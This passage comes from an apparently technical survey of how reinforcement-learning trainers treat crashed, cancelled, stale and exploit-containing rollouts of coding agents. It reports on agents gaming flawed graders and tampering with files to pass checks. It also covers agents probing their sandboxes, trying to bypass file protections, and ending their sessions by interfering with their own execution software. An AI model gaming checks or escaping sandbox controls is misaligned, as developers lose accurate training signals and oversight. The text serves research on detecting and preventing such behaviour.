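Some collapses have other causes. *LEGO-RL* (2026) examines a coding run in which the reward fell from 0.351 to 0.050 and the agent went from nine turns per rollout to one. Sandbox set-up failures never exceeded 1.6% of rollouts around the time of the collapse, too few to explain it.

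### Why faults penalise long rollouts

If faults hit every rollout with the same probability $c$, scoring them as failures would mostly add noise. The expected reward would be $(1-c)p$ instead of $p$, so the expected update would shrink without changing direction. But longer rollouts have more chances to hit a fault. Suppose each step has a 0.5% chance of a fault, and the agent can either attempt a quick fix or investigate thoroughly.

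| | Quick, 10 steps | Thorough, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate without faults | 50% | 60% |
| Rollouts that avoid a fault | 95% | 61% |
| Success rate with faults scored as failures | 48% | 36% |
| Success rate among rollouts without a fault | 50% | 60% |

Scoring faults as failures trains the agent to prefer the quick fix, even though the thorough approach works better. Dropping the spoiled rollouts before computing the baseline trains it to prefer the thorough approach instead. This is the best argument for exclusion, and it applies more to agents than to models that write a single answer.

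Developers must decide whether to exclude a rollout by whether a fault occurred, not by the outcome. In *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026), a robot's vision service went offline, the agent correctly answered that vision was down, and the grader marked the episode as a failure. The developers now treat any episode with an error connecting to that service as inconclusive, whatever its result, and run it again. Excluding only the failures would have kept the successes that happened despite a fault and inflated the success rate. In reinforcement learning, the original failing score would also have discouraged the agent from accurately reporting the outage.

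### Deciding who caused a crash

Pu and colleagues point out that an agent running arbitrary code can cause every kind of failure that the infrastructure can. Their rule therefore depends on the cause:

- If the agent caused the failure, the rollout scores 0. Examples are an infinite loop, a program that uses up the rollout's own memory, and requests that corrupt only that rollout's state.
- If the server attributes the fault to itself, the trainer drops the rollout before computing the group's mean and standard deviation. Examples are a dead server process and a rollout killed because another one on the same machine took too much memory.

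The rule can attribute a crash to the wrong cause in two ways. If it attributes a crash caused by the agent to the server, the trainer drops a real failure and the group looks more successful than it was. If it attributes a crash caused by the server to the agent, the group looks less successful than it was. Pu and colleagues call the second error conservative, which fairly describes its effect on the measured success rate, but in training it still penalises behaviour that didn't cause the crash, especially in long rollouts.

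They know of no way to attribute failures exactly when the agent's code runs among the environment's own processes. For instance, a dead server process counts as an outside fault, but the agent's code may have killed it.

In a separate software-repair run, Pu and colleagues gave a reward of −0.2 to rollouts that crashed, timed out or produced no usable patch, and a reward of 0 to those whose patch failed its tests. The two runs used different tasks and models, so they do not show which treatment works better.

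### A group with two excused crashes

Suppose that in a group of eight rollouts, four test a patch carefully, one module at a time, and four run all the tests in parallel, which can exhaust the sandbox's memory. Three of the careful rollouts succeed and one submits a wrong patch. Two of the parallel rollouts succeed and two crash. The table gives each rollout's reward minus the group mean, and the total for each approach.

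| Treatment of the crashes | Success | Wrong patch | Crash | Careful, total | Parallel, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scored as failures | 0.375 | −0.625 | −0.625 | +0.50 | −0.50 |
| Dropped before the baseline | 0.167 | −0.833 | absent | −0.33 | +0.33 |
| Masked after the baseline | 0.375 | −0.625 | 0 | +0.50 | +0.75 |
| Given a reward of −0.2 | 0.425 | −0.575 | −0.775 | +0.70 | −0.70 |

Under Pu and colleagues' rule, both crashes should score 0, and the update favours careful testing. If the crashes are wrongly attributed to the server, the trainer drops both and the update favours parallel testing, because every remaining parallel rollout succeeded. Dropping crashes removes the crash rate from the update, which is right for outside faults but wrong when the agent causes the crashes, because the agent should then learn how often its approach crashes.

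Masking crashed rollouts after computing the baseline would keep some of the training pressure against crashing, but very little when crashes are rare. As with cut-off rollouts, the fraction kept equals the share of rollouts affected, so if 2% of rollouts crash, masking keeps 2% of the pressure.

### A closed list of infrastructure errors

In *Recursive AI-Led Development of Frontier Industrial Coding Model*, Yang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) train iCoder, a 27-billion-parameter model that writes hardware designs and programs for graphics processors. The trainer compiles and runs the model's output, and counts an error as an infrastructure failure only if it is on a fixed list. It attributes every other execution failure to the model.

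The trainer tries again after a listed error. If it still has no verdict, it records a reward of −1, a marker outside the valid range of 0 to 1. Let $V$ be the set of judged answers in a group and $n$ their number. The advantage of a judged answer $j$ is

$$A_j = \frac{r_j-\bar r}{s+\epsilon}, \qquad \bar r = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k \in V} r_k, \qquad s^2 = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{k \in V} (r_k-\bar r)^2,$$

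and that of an unjudged answer is 0. The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. The trainer divides the loss by the number of judged answers, and a group with fewer than two of them contributes nothing.

Yang and colleagues explain why two simpler treatments go wrong. In a group with 3 correct answers, 3 wrong ones and 2 without a verdict, the advantages would be as follows.

| Treatment of the unjudged answers | Correct | Wrong | Unjudged |
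|---|---|---|---|
| Left out of the statistics | +0.91 | −0.91 | 0 |
| Replaced by the group mean | +1.08 | −1.08 | 0 |
| Kept at −1 | +1.05 | −0.15 | −1.35 |

Replacing a spoiled rollout's reward with the mean understates the spread of the rewards, which inflates the other rollouts' advantages by 18%. Treating the failure marker as a real reward penalises the rollouts that the broken machine spoiled most heavily and barely discourages wrong answers.

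The grader also counted some hardware tests as passes when they had stopped before finishing their checks, because there was no error message. Yang and colleagues now require an explicit pass, so a test that stops early scores 0 unless the cause is on the list.

The closed list does not fully solve the attribution problem. The infrastructure failures given as examples include simulation timeouts and graphics-processor failures, and generated code can cause either. Retrying can also raise the share of unjudged answers that caused their own crash. Suppose 5% of evaluations fail at random and another 1% of answers always crash the machine. After one retry, only about 0.25% of answers have failed twice by chance, so about 80% of the remaining unjudged answers caused their own crash. The trainer then leaves these answers unpenalized. Real outages last longer than one attempt, which would lower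 that share, but a fault that recurs over several retries on healthy machines is evidence that the answer caused it.

### Dropping groups, restoring sandboxes and removing tasks

*Orchard* (Peng, Yao et al., 2026) excludes crashed rollouts partly by selecting which rollouts to train on. Its trainer for coding agents generates up to 16 rollouts per task and picks 8, balancing successes and failures. It picks completed rollouts first and uses aborted ones only to fill gaps. A further filter removes whole groups spoiled by faults such as sandbox timeouts, and the trainer replaces them with other tasks. Because the trainer ranks rollouts by how they ended, a rollout that crashed because of the agent is as unlikely to enter the update as one that crashed because of the cluster.

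Removing a whole group for one faulty rollout wastes usable data. If 2% of rollouts fail independently, 15% of groups of 8 contain at least one failure, and if 10% fail, 57% do. When only one rollout in a group fails, removing the group discards valid comparisons among the other seven.

Zhou and colleagues' system, Belayer, resumes a crashed rollout instead of discarding it. It saves the sandbox's files and running processes together with the matching conversation, usually while the model is writing its next response. After a crash, it restores the last saved state and the agent continues from there. Belayer recovered from environment failures 1.5 to 3.5 times faster than their baseline. Resuming should also reduce the bias against long rollouts, since a late fault no longer wastes all the earlier work. But if the agent's own command caused the crash, restoring the sandbox removes that command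 from the rollout and gives the agent another try, much as automatic retries do for malformed calls.

Developers can remove some faults before training starts. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) ran each task's tests on the broken code and on the reference solution, and excluded 3,238 tasks. In 1,652 of them, the reference solution did not pass the tests. The developers classed another 583 as measurement failures, not as bad tasks, because the tests did not run reliably. No agent is involved in this screening, so it cannot discard failures that the agent caused, but it favours projects that are easy to install and test.

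An agent that never trains on faulty environments may cope badly with them after deployment. The developers of KAT-Coder-V2.5 add missing dependencies, temporary command failures and truncated output to some of their training data so that the model learns to keep diagnosing the problem. These faults leave the task solvable and the grader working, so it is fair to reward the agent for working around them.

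### Agents that damage their own sandboxes

*DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes damage that agents caused on the platform that runs DeepSeek's sandboxes. One agent ran an ordinary search of every file on the system, which triggered a bug that crashed the kernel, the core of the operating system. Another agent, working on a security exercise, crashed the kernel by running commands in its own sandbox that it should have sent to a separate target machine. A command with endless output filled tens of gigabytes of storage.

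Other damage came from agents looking for answers they were not supposed to have. One tried to get around the platform's file protections, corrupted the file system and forced it to shut down.

Each of these incidents could look like an infrastructure failure in a simple error log. Damage can also spread to other tasks on the same machine, because containers, the most common type of sandbox for coding agents, share the machine's kernel. A trainer would then have to trace the crash to a particular command in order to score that rollout as a failure without penalising the others affected. Huang and colleagues added access controls to stop agents from seeking out answers, but they say these controls are not a general defence against destructive behaviour.

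*Avalon-M1* (2026) found agents probing the platform instead of working on the task in 25 training environments. In one of these, a security contest, it happened in 23 of 146 sessions. Some agents ended their own sessions by interfering with the software that ran their commands. Verma checked the logs of a much smaller training run, found attempts to run commands that could disable the sandbox, and recommends blocking such commands. Blocking also helps training, because the rollout continues and receives an ordinary score.

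### Whether excused crashes become more common

If a trainer excludes rollouts in which the agent caused the crash, the update does not directly discourage such crashes. No published experiment appears to have measured whether they then become more common. Pu and colleagues did not log how many rollouts they excluded. They also did not repeat the training with every excluded rollout scored as a failure, a test they say would put an upper bound on the effect.

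The closest evidence is that answers cut off by a token limit became more common in the Skywork and *EasyPPO* experiments when the baseline left them out. Crashes could follow the same pattern if they mostly remove rollouts that would have failed anyway. But crashes are usually much rarer at the start, and dropping a crash does not reward it. A crash-prone approach spreads only if its surviving rollouts do better than the alternatives, as in the example with parallel tests.

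*Propensity Inference* (2026), a study of model behaviour that involved no training, shows how to check whether exclusions are likely to cause bias. About 6% of its samples failed to complete. The researchers scanned the error messages and found that over 95% came from external infrastructure. The failures also clustered in short periods when every new run failed, so most probably happened before the model wrote anything.

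A trainer could run the same check at every step by recording each excluded rollout's last command, its length and the state of other sandboxes on the machine. Simultaneous failures in unrelated rollouts suggest an outage or a crash in another sandbox on the same machine. Failures that follow the same kind of command on different machines suggest that the agent is causing them. If the number of these failures rose, it would be the first direct evidence that excluding crashed rollouts makes crashes more common.

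## Cancelling slow rollouts and rejecting stale ones

Trainers also remove rollouts that neither failed nor crashed, because waiting for them would slow the run or because the model has changed since they began. These rules affect what the model learns from, though developers usually describe them as scheduling.

### Keeping the first rollouts to finish

A few very long rollouts can delay a training step while most of the machines sit idle. One common fix is over-provisioning, where the system launches more rollouts than it needs, trains on the first to finish and cancels the rest. *T1* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) used it to train a 122-billion-parameter agent that works in a Linux command line, sometimes for more than 300 turns. The scheduler launches 560 rollouts, each on a different task, and keeps the first 512. In one measured step, it cancelled 48 of 561. The counter of completed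 rollouts showed a full batch, so the cancellations did not show up there.

Completion time depends on the kind of task, its difficulty and how the agent works, so rollouts from quick tasks are more likely to be used in the update. Shuffling the launch order doesn't remove this bias, because a slow task is slow whenever it starts. Yang and colleagues say that the cancelled rollouts come disproportionately from the hardest kinds of task, but they give no breakdown. Cancelling 8.6% of rollouts could remove most of those from one kind of task. For example, if slow tasks supply 56 of the 560 rollouts and all 48 cancellations fall on them, their share of the batch drops from 10% to 1.6%.

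The T1 agent earns credit for each test it passes, so it can learn from partial progress on tasks it cannot yet finish. Cancellation works against this because a cancelled rollout never reaches the grader.

A cancelled rollout receives no penalty, just like a truncated one that the trainer drops before computing the baseline. But the cut-off for cancellation varies with the batch, because the scheduler cancels roughly the slowest 48 rollouts however long they take. Cancellations therefore can't dominate the batch as truncations did in the *EasyPPO* experiments. Rollouts still grew longer during training, from an average of about 10 turns to 21.

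After training, many of the agent's remaining failures were on tasks where it ran out of time after hundreds of turns. Yang and colleagues link these failures to the long rollouts missing from training. This is plausible, but the tasks may simply be the hardest ones.

T1 uses PPO with one rollout per task, which makes single rollouts easy to cancel. Under GRPO, cancelling the slowest rollouts in a group would change the average reward that the others are compared against. A GRPO trainer can instead keep the first whole groups to finish, but this also favours quick tasks.

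### Resuming unfinished rollouts

An alternative to cancelling slow rollouts is to pause them. *APRIL* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) requests 512 answers per step, stops once 256 are complete, and stores the unfinished ones. The next step resumes those first, and the updated model writes the rest of each answer. On mathematics, this raised tokens generated per second by an average of 22.5% with models of 4 and 8 billion parameters.

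Accuracy on AIME 2024 was an average of 2.1 points higher with resumption across twelve comparisons. Most of this gain came from two increases of 8.2 and 12.8 points, both for the smaller model trained on the same dataset. The other ten comparisons averaged a gain of 0.4 points. In several ordinary runs, answers suddenly grew until they all hit the length limit and scores fell, which never happened with resumption. The two large gains may therefore reflect failures in the ordinary runs. The results suggest that resuming answers did no general harm, even though about 40% of the tokens in a typical step came from earlier versions of the model.

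Resuming an agent is harder because the trainer also has to preserve the sandbox. Yang and colleagues list this as future work. Older versions of the model generated part of each resumed rollout, so a filter for stale rollouts may reject it.

### Rejecting rollouts by age

Many systems generate rollouts and update the model at the same time. A rollout's staleness is the number of updates the model has received since writing it. Li, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?*, split staleness into two parts:

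$$\bar{k} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(c-v_t)}_{\text{while generating}} + \underbrace{(j-c)}_{\text{while waiting}}$$

Here $T$ is the rollout's length in tokens, $v_t$ is the model version that generated token $t$, $c$ is the version when the rollout finished, and $j$ is the version about to be trained on it. Longer rollouts take longer to generate, while waiting time depends mostly on how many finished rollouts are in the queue. A rule that rejects the stalest rollouts therefore removes long ones more often.

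Suppose a long rollout is spread evenly over eight model versions and then waits for two updates. Its staleness is 3.5 + 2 = 5.5. A short rollout that is generated under one version and then waits for four updates has a staleness of 4. The rule rejects the long rollout first, although the short one waited twice as long.

Li and colleagues found that when a fixed model solved maths problems in several turns with code, the questions it answered less accurately tended to have staler rollouts. In a separate single-turn maths experiment, a run that rejected stale rollouts had a higher training reward late in training than a synchronous run, which does not let rollouts go stale. These results suggest that the filter was removing hard questions, which made the batch easier and raised its average reward without a matching gain in ability. Li and colleagues did not measure the difficulty of the rejected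 questions, so they say only that an easier mix may explain part of the higher reward.

The paper's method, PACE, rejects rollouts only when too many are queueing. It counts waiting time in full but discounts generation time if the updated model still gives similar probabilities to the part of the rollout already written. If this change in probabilities ranks at the 40th percentile of recent rollouts, generation time gets a weight of about 0.16. The long rollout in the example scores about 2.6, so PACE rejects it later than a short rollout that waited for four updates, all counted in full.

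The table gives average accuracy on six maths competitions and the time per update in a six-GPU test.

| Training method | Single answers | Several turns with code | Seconds per update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synchronous | 41.1% | 45.1% | 97.0 |
| Asynchronous, no rejection | 36.3% | 29.2% | 26.2 |
| Reject by staleness | 39.2% | 45.8% | 26.5 |
| PACE | 41.3% | 47.9% | 28.2 |

Rejecting stale rollouts worked much better than training on all rollouts, especially in multi-turn tasks. On single-answer tasks, though, it scored below synchronous training despite its higher training reward, as one would expect if the reward was misleading. PACE added 2.1 points in both settings. That gain is consistent with the concern about hard questions, but PACE also changes how stale the retained rollouts are, and the comparison includes no measure of variation between runs.

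A trainer could check for the bias by recording the pass rate and length of every rejected group. Some of the hard groups would have been all failures and carried no signal, so the number of rejected groups with both successes and failures matters most.

### Rejecting a whole rollout for one token

Some trainers reject rollouts based on how much the model's probabilities have changed, regardless of the rollout's age. Even without delay, the generation software and the training software compute slightly different probabilities. In a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks, a rounding difference can send a token to a different sub-network and sharply change a probability.

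Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, argue that ignoring only the affected tokens is not enough, because every later token depends on them. Their main rule uses the KL divergence to measure how far apart the two probability distributions are at each token. If the divergence exceeds a threshold at any token, the trainer masks the whole rollout.

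As with the void-turn filter, longer rollouts are more likely to be masked. If each token exceeds the threshold with probability $p$, independently of the others, a rollout of $T$ tokens survives with probability $(1-p)^T$. For $p = 0.0001$:

| Tokens written by the model | Share of rollouts that survive |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 90% |
| 5,000 | 61% |
| 10,000 | 37% |
| 30,000 | 5% |
| 60,000 | 0.2% |

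An agent can easily write 30,000 tokens over a long task. Improbable tokens tend to come in clusters, so for the same average number of violations, more long rollouts would survive than in the table.

This kind of rejection doesn't necessarily teach the agent to prefer short work. Suppose an agent chooses equally often between a 1,000-token approach that succeeds 30% of the time and a 30,000-token approach that succeeds 60% of the time. If rejection is unrelated to success and the trainer applies the mask after computing the baseline, the update still favours the longer approach, at about half the usual strength. Learning to carry out the longer approach well suffers more, because only one in twenty of those rollouts contributes to the update.

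The length-neutral correction replaces the worst token with an average over the rollout. In its simplest form, the trainer keeps a rollout if

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lvert\rho_t-1\rvert \le \delta,$$

where $\rho_t$ is the token's probability under the current model divided by its probability when generated. Li and colleagues recommend a threshold $\delta$ between 0.03 and 0.10. A fuller version gives more weight to early tokens, because more text depends on them, and divides by the total weight. With either version, a long rollout is no longer more likely to be rejected merely because it contains more tokens.

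Averaging can also hide the sharp mismatches that the original rule was meant to catch. One token that has become 900 times more probable adds 0.9 to the average in a 1,000-token rollout but only 0.03 in a 30,000-token rollout. A token whose probability has fallen almost to zero adds at most $1/T$ in a rollout of $T$ tokens, so the average rises very little when text has become very improbable under the current model.

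The experiments, on an 8-billion-parameter maths model, tested neither of these corrections. They did test a limit on the average KL divergence, which should also be roughly neutral to length. It kept training stable, as did the limit on the worst token. Looser versions of the two limits failed separately but worked together. The combination would still reject long rollouts more often than short ones, because it includes the worst-token limit.

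### Stopping a group and resuming it later

If a group is likely to end with equal rewards, a trainer can save time by stopping it before all its rollouts finish. The risk is that one of the remaining rollouts would have earned a different reward. *ARC* (Zhang, Wo and colleagues, 2026) reduces this risk by making the decision reversible.

ARC checks the answers in a group as they finish and uses past groups to estimate the probability that the complete group will have mixed rewards. It stops the group when that probability falls below a threshold, which is the work left to finish the group divided by the work needed to find a mixed replacement. For example, a group of 16 with 4 answers finished has three quarters of its work left. If 40% of new groups turn out to be mixed, finding a replacement takes 2.5 groups on average, so the threshold is 0.75/2.5, or 30%. ARC lowers the threshold when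 few replacements are available.

Stopping groups whose first results match is most likely to discard mixed groups when tasks are hard or nearly solved. If finishing order is unrelated to correctness, 58% of mixed groups of 16 begin with four matching results when the pass rate is 0.1, compared with 12.5% when it is 0.5. Permanently discarding these groups would therefore remove many of the rare successes that dynamic sampling keeps.

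ARC instead sets aside a stopped group with its finished answers and generates the missing ones later. The table compares ARC, on mathematics with a 35-billion-parameter model, to a trainer that finishes every group.

| | Finish every group | Stop and discard | ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed groups retained | all | 80.6% | 98.9% |
| Change in rollout time | – | −38.9% | −37.4% |
| Median answer length in training, tokens | 16,403 | 19,774 | 17,746 |
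| Average maths accuracy | 89.0% | 88.6% | 88.7% |

Parking recovered nearly all the lost groups with little extra time, and brought answer lengths closer to those of the trainer that finished every group. The accuracy differences are within noise, but each run lasted only 20 steps, too few to show whether losing a fifth of the mixed groups is harmful over time.

Zhang and colleagues don't let ARC stop a group again after resuming it. In an early version without that rule, groups stopped and restarted about eight times on average, and each training step took 55% longer than before. The number of parking places has to suit the workload. In a run with a smaller model, ARC retained 92.9% of the mixed groups with 16 places and 99.6% with 64.

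ARC might be easier to use with agents than APRIL, because it restarts unfinished rollouts from the beginning and so doesn't need to restore their sandboxes. But restarting discards the progress of slow rollouts while keeping the quick ones, which could make the group's rollouts shorter on average. In the maths experiment, average length was within 0.4% of normal. A resumed group can also compare answers from two versions of the model, and Zhang and colleagues did not measure how this affects the advantages.

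Of these early-stopping methods, only Zhai and Wang's rule for the household agent was tested on an agent. It stops a group when its first ten actions are nearly identical. They repeated a 60-iteration training run with four random seeds, and the rule reduced total time by 10.7%. Success on unseen tasks was 44.0% with the rule and 41.5% without it, but the difference was not statistically significant. Any real gain may have come from larger updates, because removing groups with zero advantage made the average gradient 16% larger at the same learning rate.

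Unlike ARC, this rule discards stopped groups permanently. The few mixed groups that it wrongly stopped in the earlier analysis accounted for about 3% of the total advantage signal. Most successes come after step 15, so training never shows how a stopped group would have ended. Because Zhai and Wang set the threshold once, before training, the error rate could rise unnoticed as the agent changes. Running a small random sample of the flagged groups to the end would reveal this and take little extra time.

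## Dropping a behaviour compared with penalising it

Many of the filters described so far remove one kind of behaviour from training and leave the rest. An agent may keep doing something that never appears in its training data, and whether the behaviour fades depends on how the trainer treats the remaining rollouts. Truncation rose in some experiments that dropped truncated rollouts, and an agent still produced void turns despite a filter against them. Nobody has measured whether excused crashes become more common.

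### How the baseline changes the effect of a filter

Let $q$ be the probability that the trainer keeps a rollout, $m$ the success rate among kept rollouts and $b$ the baseline. With pass/fail rewards, and ignoring clipping and division by the standard deviation, the expected update is

$$q\nabla m + (m-b)\nabla q.$$

The earlier formulas for dropping and masking cut-off rollouts are special cases. The first term makes kept rollouts more successful. The second changes how often the agent produces them, so it acts directly on the removed behaviour.

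Suppose an agent exploits a flaw in the grader in 20% of rollouts and gets a reward of 1 each time. It solves the task properly in 25% of the other rollouts. The trainer removes all the exploiting rollouts from the update.

| Treatment of the exploits | Baseline | $m-b$ | Direct effect on exploiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped, with no baseline for the rest | 0 | +0.25 | discourages it |
| Dropped before the baseline | 0.25 | 0 | none |
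| Scored as failures, then masked after the baseline | 0.20 | +0.05 | discourages it slightly |
| Masked after a baseline that includes their reward of 1 | 0.40 | −0.15 | encourages it |

The first row resembles supervised training on successful examples, where making the examples more likely makes everything else less likely. In the last row, the exploits raise the baseline so much that honest rollouts score poorly against it. Even though the update contains no exploits, it makes honest rollouts less likely overall and exploits more likely.

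Even when there is no direct effect on exploiting, the first term can make it more or less common, because the same weights produce honest and dishonest rollouts. If successful honest rollouts contain precursors of the exploit (steps that often lead to it), reinforcing those rollouts also makes the exploit more likely.

### Exploits dropped with perfect labels

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) reports the most direct test of dropping. Wong and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, on 992 programming problems with a flawed grader. Each of the 400 steps used 16 problems and 16 answers per problem, and the model answered without writing out its reasoning. Without any filter, exploiting the grader became the dominant behaviour in all ten runs.

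In another ten runs, the trainer used labels that were always correct to drop every exploit before computing the group's mean and standard deviation. Exploitation still became common in four of them. Dropping exploits therefore helped considerably, but it did not reliably prevent exploitation even with a perfect detector.

Wong and colleagues attribute the failures to answers that stayed in the data. They counted an answer as an exploit only if it was wrong and fooled the grader, so filtering left in failed attempts at the exploit and correct answers that attempted it unnecessarily. In one run they plot, these made up most of the remaining answers.

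A correct answer that also attempts the exploit gets a positive advantage, so the update reinforces the attempt along with the solution. The filter may also make attempts look more useful than they are. Suppose 8 of 16 answers attempt the exploit. Two of these are correct, five are wrong but fool the grader, and one is wrong and doesn't fool it. Of the 8 answers without an attempt, 2 are correct and 6 are wrong. The table shows the total advantage of each kind of answer, not divided by the standard deviation.

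| Treatment of the five exploits | With an attempt | Without an attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Reward of 1 | +2.50 | −2.50 |
| Dropped before the baseline | +0.91 | −0.91 |
| Scored as failures | 0 | 0 |
| Reward of −1 | −2.50 | +2.50 |

Attempting the exploit doesn't improve real accuracy here, since a quarter of the answers are correct either way. But dropping the exploits removes five wrong answers from the attempts and none from the other answers. Two of the three remaining attempts are correct, compared with two of the eight other answers, so the update still favours attempts. The same bias appeared in the earlier example where a trainer dropped only the wrong answers that used no tool.

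In these runs, the trainer still applied the KL penalty to dropped answers, which weakly discouraged the exploit because the reference model did not exploit the grader. The penalty's coefficient was only 0.001, and four runs drifted into exploitation anyway.

In later experiments, Wong and colleagues widen the filter by using a detector set to flag answers generously, which drops many attempts as well. In the example above, dropping all eight attempts would leave none to reinforce, but it would still not teach the model to avoid them, and it would discard two correct solutions.

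Precursors can also appear in a model's reasoning. Azarbal reports that training on perfectly labelled outcomes can increase a model's tendency to exploit graders, even when the test tasks come from the same distribution as the training tasks. The experiment used a form of context distillation, in which a model generates answers under one prompt and is then trained on them under another. In an analysis accompanying *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*, half of the reasoning traces mentioned a test case and 32% stated an intention to pass the tests. This procedure differs from filtering in reinforcement learning because the prompt changes, but the result shows that training data can be harmful even when the final answers are honest.

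An agent's rollout can contain more precursors to an exploit than a single answer can. For example, an agent might spend several turns looking for a weakness in the grader, find none and then solve the task properly. A filter that checks only for successful exploits would keep this rollout, and GRPO would reinforce the search as strongly as the solution.

### Penalties and early filtering in Countdown-Code

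Penalising an exploit acts on the behaviour directly. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Countdown-Code* with an arithmetic puzzle in which a model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The model submits its solution as code and can pass the check by solving the puzzle or by tampering with the files. The trainer rewards passing the check, and a separate measure records whether the model solved the puzzle.

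OpenAI's o4-mini produced about 16,000 example solutions, and Khalifa and colleagues applied an ordinary filter, keeping the 15,599 that passed the check. About 1.2% of these had passed by cheating, and supervised training on the full set unintentionally taught Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct the exploit. The model almost never cheated at first, but reinforcement learning then raised its cheating rate to over 96%. The same model did not learn to cheat when it went through reinforcement learning without the examples.

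The penalty reduces the reward for an exploit from 1 to $1-p$, where $p$ is 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. An honest solution still earns 1 and a failure 0. All three penalties brought cheating below 20%, and larger penalties did so faster. The share of puzzles the model solved without cheating kept rising. The effect carried over to other programming tasks. On the HumanEval benchmark, the share of passing solutions that exploited visible tests fell from 38% to 15% as the penalty increased.

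Such a mild penalty works only if the group also contains honest solutions. In a group with 8 exploits rewarded 0.25 each and 8 failures rewarded 0, GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so the advantages are +1 and −1, exactly as they would be without the penalty. If 4 rollouts are honest solutions, 4 are exploits and 8 are failures, the mean is about 0.31, so the exploits fall below it and get negative advantages. The model had learned from thousands of honest solutions before this training, so it had an alternative to exploits. An agent facing tasks that it can pass only by cheating would need a penalty larger than 1, which gives an exploit a lower reward than a failure.

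Removing all the cheating examples before supervised training worked even better. Cheating stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning, and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles, the highest of any treatment.

The two filters acted at different stages, which may explain why this result differs from the four failed runs in the perfect-label experiment. In Countdown-Code, the trainer removed the cheating examples before the model had learned from them, and supervised training then made honest solutions more likely. The programming model in the perfect-label experiment kept sampling the exploit, so filtering had to stop an existing behaviour. Countdown-Code's example solutions probably also contained fewer precursors to cheating. Failed attempts had already been excluded because they did not pass the check, and o4-mini tended to cheat when it could not find a solution, so few honest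 solutions would have included an attempt to cheat.

A model trained on clean examples can still discover an exploit by itself. Two of the eight models that Khalifa and colleagues trained without any examples learned to cheat from reinforcement learning alone. Filtering the supervised data would not have removed the cause of the cheating in those two models.

Incomplete filtering gave mixed results. Khalifa and colleagues trained three smaller models on sets of 2,000 examples in which 5%, 10% or 20% showed cheating. For Qwen2.5-3B, cheating levelled off at about 19% with the 5% set and at 45% to 52% with the others. For Llama-3.2-3B, it reached about 80% with all three sets, and the cleaner data only delayed the rise. A filter that misses a few examples may therefore delay an exploit without preventing it.

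Filtering examples requires checking each one against the real objective once, while a penalty requires a detector that runs throughout training. For these puzzles, a simple file comparison was enough to serve as the detector. Khalifa and colleagues recommend filtering in advance where feasible and using a penalty otherwise. They did not test dropping exploits during reinforcement learning, so they have no direct comparison between that and the penalty.

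Dropping has a benefit over penalising when the detector is imperfect. Suppose the detector misses one of the five exploits in the earlier group of 16 answers. If the trainer drops the other four, the missed exploit has an advantage of 0.58. If the trainer gives them a reward of −1 instead, the group's mean reward falls and the missed exploit's advantage rises to 0.94. The penalty discourages the detected exploits more strongly, but it also reinforces the missed one more. If the detector flags an honest answer by mistake, dropping only loses that answer, whereas the penalty trains the model away from it.

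### When discarding worked better than punishing

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) reports a case where discarding harmful experience worked better than penalising it. The agents, which are not language models, learn to estimate the value of each action from stored transitions. Each transition records one step as a state, an action, a reward and the next state.

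Before storing a surprising transition, the method trains two copies of the agent, one on the existing memory and the other on that memory plus the new transition. It then scores both copies using the original agent's current estimates of reward and value. If the copy trained on the new transition scores lower, the agent discards the transition and restarts the episode. If those estimates are always within $\epsilon$ of the true return, the method rejects every transition that would reduce the true return by more than $2\epsilon$.

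In the test environment, the agent is supposed to move a box upwards, but one cell gives a misleading bonus that encourages moving it down. Discarding rejected transitions prevented this exploit more effectively than keeping them in memory and replacing their rewards with a large negative number.

Opryshko and colleagues attribute this to an effect on the detector. Punished transitions accumulate in memory, and both copies of the agent learn from them to avoid the bonus. When the agent next finds the bonus, adding that transition no longer changes the copy's behaviour much, so the two copies score about the same and the method can accept the transition with its original reward. Discarding keeps punishments out of memory, so comparing the copies still shows what the agent would learn from the bonus.

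The result therefore concerns a detector that depends on the agent's own training data. The perfect labels in the programming experiment and the file comparison in Countdown-Code did not depend on that data, so a penalty could not have weakened them in this way.

Discarding also has a stronger effect in this kind of learning. If the agent never stores a transition with the bonus, it has no record of that reward, and the steps leading to the bonus gain no value from it. Under GRPO, any successful rollout that contains such a step can reinforce it. The method also evaluates a transition by the behaviour it would lead to, so it could reject an early step that a filter for completed exploits would keep.

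The method's other requirements limit how far the result applies to language-model agents. It did no better than ordinary training unless the agent had initial experience without exploits. In the box environment, 300 steps of such experience were enough in all ten runs. The method slowed training on simulated robots by a factor of 1.8 to 4.2, even though it checked only transitions with unexpected rewards. Copying and retraining a large language model for each suspicious rollout would take far more compute.

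A cruder filter discarded every transition whose reward differed enough from the predicted reward. It performed worse than the full method because it also removed surprising transitions the agent needed to learn from.

### Training on successes alone

Filters can also change behaviour through what they keep. Xiong and colleagues tested this with RAFT++, which trains only on the highest-scoring answers to each question, so failures have no direct role. On mathematics, RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO at first, but its progress slowed after about 100 iterations and GRPO eventually overtook it. GRPO's final average was 56.3% on the Qwen model and 28.4% on the Llama model, compared with 56.1% and 27.6% for RAFT++.

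The model's answers lost variety much faster under RAFT++. Xiong and colleagues argue that the model therefore explored too few alternative solutions, and that negative examples help preserve variety. Looser clipping kept the answers more varied and improved RAFT++ later in training, which supports their argument.

Part of the narrowing may come from questions the model already answers correctly every time. GRPO gives these answers zero advantage, but RAFT++ trains on all of them. This makes the solutions the model sampled more likely, even though the alternatives are equally good. An agent trained this way could settle on one routine early and lose others that it would need on harder tasks.

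### Positive-only and negative-only training

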